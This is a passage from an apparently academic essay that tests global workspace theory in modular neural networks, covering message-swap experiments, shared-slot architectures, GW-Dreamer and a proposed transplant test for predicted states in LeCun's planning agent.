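The test works only because Bill is in different places in the two sets of records. If he were in the hospital in both, relaying and recombining would give the same answer. Experiments by He and Wu showed that this difference matters, using two networks with the same architecture but different training data. With the simpler swap, both networks gave the answer from the saved run in all 512 cases. With the three-answer version, one network relayed in all 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512. The test also correctly identified the computation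 in all 4,096 cases on four reference networks, each built so that only one of the two computations was possible.

The four main models answered 98% of the questions that needed both sets of records, and this share fell by 69 to 78 percentage points when the workspace was off. After the swap, they gave the recombined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), compared with 0.4% without the swap. They relayed in 1.0% of cases.

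The message worked by changing what the answering module looked up. When He and Wu kept the swapped message but restored the query the module had originally made to its records, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing the changed query without the message had the same effect as the swap equally often. A predicted state could work similarly in LeCun's agent if, for example, a prediction that a cup will tip led some module to retrieve the last spill from memory.

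In another version, one module had information about who held each object, and three receivers had records of people's locations, colours and access rights. When a single message was swapped for one from a saved run, all three receivers gave the answers expected from combining it with their own records in 84% of 1,024 episodes, against 3% without the swap. They never jointly copied the three answers from the saved run. So one message can serve several receivers that hold different information. But all three receivers do the same job of looking up a person in a list. Tait and colleagues ask for two functions that differ in a non-trivial way, so they might count these as one. The cost module, actor and memory in LeCun's agent differ much more.

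### Workspaces that modules ignore

He and Wu also trained two models with most of the parts that workspace theorists ask for: four modules, competition to write, and a broadcast to every module. But in these models, one module read all the records. Both models answered every test question correctly. When the researchers zeroed everything the modules received from the workspace, the models still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly. Replacing the broadcast with one from another run changed none of the 2,048 answers.

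The module with all the records could look up the holder and then the holder's location without help. The part of the network that produced words also read the workspace, and zeroing it there reduced the number of correct answers by 405. But the modules hardly used what the workspace broadcast to them. These models arguably satisfy GWT-3, which requires only that information be available to the modules, but they would not satisfy Dennett's account, which requires the information to have wide effects.

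Training can also determine whether a module recombines or relays, so two systems built from the same diagram could divide the work between their modules differently. In one group of four networks, the sending module could read both sets of records, and the researchers scrambled the answering module's records on a quarter of the training questions that needed both sets. All four networks learned to relay, each doing so in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, even though the answering module's records were reliable for the other three quarters of those questions.

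A receiver that only relays a message still uses it in a weak sense, since a different message produces a different answer. He and Wu want more because they take global workspace theory to be about receivers that process what they receive in their own way. That seems a fair reading of Baars, who wrote of each audience member interpreting the common signal with its own local knowledge.

Switching a channel off can also understate how much it is used. In two further models, the record-reading modules used workspace messages that they could also manage without, because they had a second route between them and the researchers had trained them to work with the workspace off. With the workspace zeroed, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. Swapping a message, however, changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

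### Direct messages and shared slots

In the point-to-point design, each receiving module gets messages directly from the other modules. In the slot design, modules write to a small shared store that all of them read. He and Wu trained two models of each type and tested each on 512 cases. The table shows how often the models gave the recombined answer.

| Design | No swap | One message swapped | Three messages swapped |
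|---|---|---|---|
| Point-to-point, first model | 23 | 410 | Not reported |
| Point-to-point, second model | 18 | 399 | Not reported |
| Slots, first model | 22 | 235 | 432 |
| Slots, second model | 24 | 213 | 416 |

The slot models spread their content over several rounds of writing, so a single swap replaces only part of it. This is why direct messages seem to do better in the middle column. With all three messages swapped, the slot models recombined about as often as they could answer the corresponding questions without any intervention. The results show that modules can recombine what they receive without a shared workspace, but they don't show that either design makes better use of messages.

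This experiment does not quite test LeCun's wiring, because the point-to-point receivers use learned attention to weigh messages from different senders, and the weights can change with the question. In LeCun's agent, the cost module always takes its predictions from the world model. But fixed connections would probably have been enough for this task, since only one other module had the missing fact.

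Competition was also unnecessary for the content to be used, and mainly concentrated it in one message. He and Wu fixed the mixture weights at one fifth each for the four modules and an empty option, so that no message could win. With three messages swapped, these models gave the recombined answer in 2,001 of 2,048 cases, the same number as the models with learned competition. With one message swapped, they did so in 1,835 cases, compared with 1,990 for the models with learned competition.

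So modules can use messages without a workspace, and can also fail to use the messages a workspace broadcasts. An experiment showing that the cost module, actor and memory of LeCun's agent all use the world model's predictions would meet Dennett's demand for effects, but it would not be evidence of selection or a shared channel.

### What shared channels do for performance

Earlier experiments tested whether modules perform better with a shared channel. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) started from networks whose modules exchange information in pairs through attention, and replaced these exchanges with a few shared slots. Modules compete to write to the slots, and then every module reads them.

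In one task, a network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls. The separation score in the table is higher when the network represents different balls separately.

| Communication | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 shared slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 shared slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 shared slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 shared slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
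| 10 shared slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A workspace of the right size helped a great deal here, but one with two slots did worse than pairwise communication, and one with ten lost most of the advantage. This gives some support to Baars's idea that wide access goes with small capacity, at least as a matter of good design. The best number of slots presumably depends on the task.

The benefit was smaller on other tasks. When tracking a hidden object through a video, the best shared-workspace network chose the right location 71.3% of the time, against 70.8% for an ordinary transformer. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Networks that learned one Atari game and then another scored higher with a workspace than without, by a median factor of 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second.

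Goyal and colleagues also tested whether a workspace helps only because it gives information two steps to travel. A transformer that repeated its pairwise attention in every layer did clearly worse than the workspace on questions about the relations between shapes. Emptying the workspace at each layer slowed learning. Both results suggest that a lasting shared store helps beyond providing the extra step. But the experiments measured only performance, so they can't show whether a given module combined shared content with its own knowledge, relayed it or ignored it. The pairwise networks also used learned attention, which makes them more flexible than LeCun's planning loop.

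*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) is mainly about flexible routing. Its network adds two digits using an input module, a module that adds one and an output module. To add three to two, a learned router opens the input gate to put "2" in the workspace, opens the gate of the add-one module three times, and then opens the output gate. In the final stage of training, the router is not given the correct order. On numbers left out of training, the network did better than a transformer and a standard recurrent network in every condition but one.

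The comparison somewhat favored the workspace, because in the version tested on new numbers the researchers had built the add-one module by hand, while the other networks had to learn arithmetic from examples. The router tends to open one gate at a time, so content reaches the next module rather than all of them at once. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the flexibility argument than for global broadcast. A router like this could connect a world model to a speech module when a warning was needed. LeCun's planning loop has no equivalent, unless a builder designs the configurator to work as one.

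### A world model inside a workspace

Researchers have also combined a Dreamer-style world model with a workspace. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) trained an agent called GW-Dreamer to move a coloured shape to the centre of a picture and turn it upright. The agent receives a small image and a list of the shape's properties, such as position, size and colour. Two encoders turn these inputs into a single workspace vector of ten numbers, and two decoders can turn the vector back into an image or a list of properties. The decoders are trained to recover both, even when only one was encoded.

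The world model takes the workspace vector and an action, and predicts the next workspace vector, the reward and whether the task is over. It can use its own prediction as input to predict further steps. In LeCun's terms, the predicted state is in a format that other parts of the agent could decode.

GW-Dreamer performed well after about 20,000 steps in the environment, while the standard Dreamer needed about 200,000. GW-Dreamer had an advantage because its workspace had already been trained on random samples. But a version of Dreamer with pretrained encoders and no workspace also needed about 200,000 steps, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference. Maytié and colleagues tested GW-Dreamer in only one simple environment, where its final performance was slightly lower than the standard Dreamer's.

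The Dreamer version with a workspace also kept working when the researchers removed either the image or the list of properties, whereas the versions without a workspace failed completely. This is partly because the researchers set the missing input's weight to 0 and the other input's weight to 1, so the workspace did not have to detect which input was missing. A robot whose camera failed would have to detect the failure itself.

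GW-Dreamer does little broadcasting while it learns to act. The two inputs normally enter with fixed weights of 0.5 each, so they don't compete. The actor and critic read the world model's internal state of 64 numbers, not the workspace vector. The decoders play no part in choosing actions. Only the world model takes the predicted workspace vector as input.

The workspace format could still be useful for broadcast in VanRullen and Kanai's sense, since GW-Dreamer's decoders can translate it into the formats for images and properties. If a kitchen robot's world model made predictions in such a format, an engineer could add a speech module by training one encoder and one decoder, without changing the world model. The speech module could then read the world model's prediction of a spill. But GW-Dreamer's agent does not send a prediction through several decoders to modules that act on it.

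### Removing slots

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, trained agents in a small grid world to see two cues, cross a room and report both. The agents had a workspace of up to four slots. They reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with four slots, 28.1% with two and none with the workspace off.

These figures show that the agents depended on the workspace, but the design made this almost unavoidable. Phua sent the cues only through the workspace, so an agent without it had nothing to report. The design could also describe an ordinary memory buffer. New content goes into the first empty slot, or replaces the content of one particular slot if all are full, so there is no competition for entry. In the basic workspace agent, one module reads the slots and chooses the actions.

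Phua also reports a "global broadcast index", which fell from 0.66 with four slots to 0.03 with two. The name is misleading, because the index measures how evenly each slot resembles the other slots, not which modules read them. For each slot, it is 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is slot j's share of that slot's total similarity to the others. With two slots, each has only one other slot to resemble, so that other slot's share is 1 and the index is close to 0 whatever the slots contain. With four equally similar slots, the three shares are each one third and the index is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67, so most of the reported drop follows from the formula.

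In a smaller set of runs, Phua trained a simple decoder to read a cue from the agent's internal state during the delay. The decoder worked about equally well with one, two, three or four slots, although agents with two slots usually failed to report both cues. The decoder had an easier task because it had to recover only one cue, but the result is still a reason not to treat successful decoding, which shows that information is present, as proof that the agent can use it.

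The basic workspace agent was also very sensitive to noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, about 4% of the size of the normal signal, lowered its reporting accuracy from 100% to 75%. Phua attributes this to broadcasting, which spreads errors along with information. That may happen in larger systems, but this agent had a single reader, and the experiment didn't compare it with an agent that had several. Agents with an added module that monitors the workspace kept more than 80% accuracy at noise of 0.50. They were similarly robust with the monitor off, so their robustness probably came at least partly from how they were trained.

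### A transplant test for predicted states

He and Wu's test could be adapted to a planning agent. The test requires a message that researchers can replace, and readers that would give different answers if they ignored the message, relayed it or combined it with their own information. The design proposed below is for the kitchen robot, which would need an actor with a trained policy that reads predicted states.

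Suppose the tray holds a cup and a jug. The world model predicts that the cup will tip in the cup situation and that the jug will tip in the jug situation. The researchers save the jug prediction, return to the cup situation and replace the cup prediction with it. The robot's modules have different information in the two situations. In the jug situation, the cost module assigns a cost of 9 to spilling the jug, the actor's instructions are to stop if the jug tips, and the memory module records that the jug last spilled on Friday.

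| Reader | Its information in the cup situation | If it ignores the swap | If it relays | If it recombines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost module | A spill costs 2 for the cup and 5 for the jug | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Actor | Slow down for the cup, steady the jug by hand | Slow down | Stop | Steady the jug |
| Memory, asked when the object last spilled | Monday for the cup, Wednesday for the jug | Monday | Friday | Wednesday |

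Relaying is possible only if the world model already encodes the costs, the instructions or the dates and includes them in its prediction. The built-in part of LeCun's cost module would almost certainly recombine, because the designer wrote it to compute a cost from whatever state it receives. It is harder to predict whether the actor and the memory would recombine. If all three did so after the same swap, several different functions in the robot would be using the same prediction, which is more than He and Wu showed with their three receivers.

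The actor needs an extra check, because information about the prediction can also reach it through the cost module. The researchers should give the swapped prediction only to the cost module, then only to the actor's policy. If the action changes only in the first case, the actor is responding to the cost and not to the predicted state. They could also swap two predictions with the same cost and gradient, such as the leaning cup and the pan of soup in the earlier example, since only a policy that reads the state could respond differently to them.

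Planning creates two practical problems. A planner like V-JEPA 2's makes thousands of predictions for each action, so replacing one would rarely change what the robot does. Researchers would have to measure what each reader does with that prediction, or replace the corresponding prediction in every candidate plan. The world model also uses each prediction to make the next one, so a swap affects all the later ones. Holding the later predictions fixed would isolate the effect of the swapped one.

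DreamerV3 would be convenient for a first trial because five networks read its state and researchers can replace that state directly. Replacing it would probably change the output of all five. But the trained agent acts only on the actor's output, so a change in the other four outputs would show that those networks can read the state, not that the agent uses their outputs.
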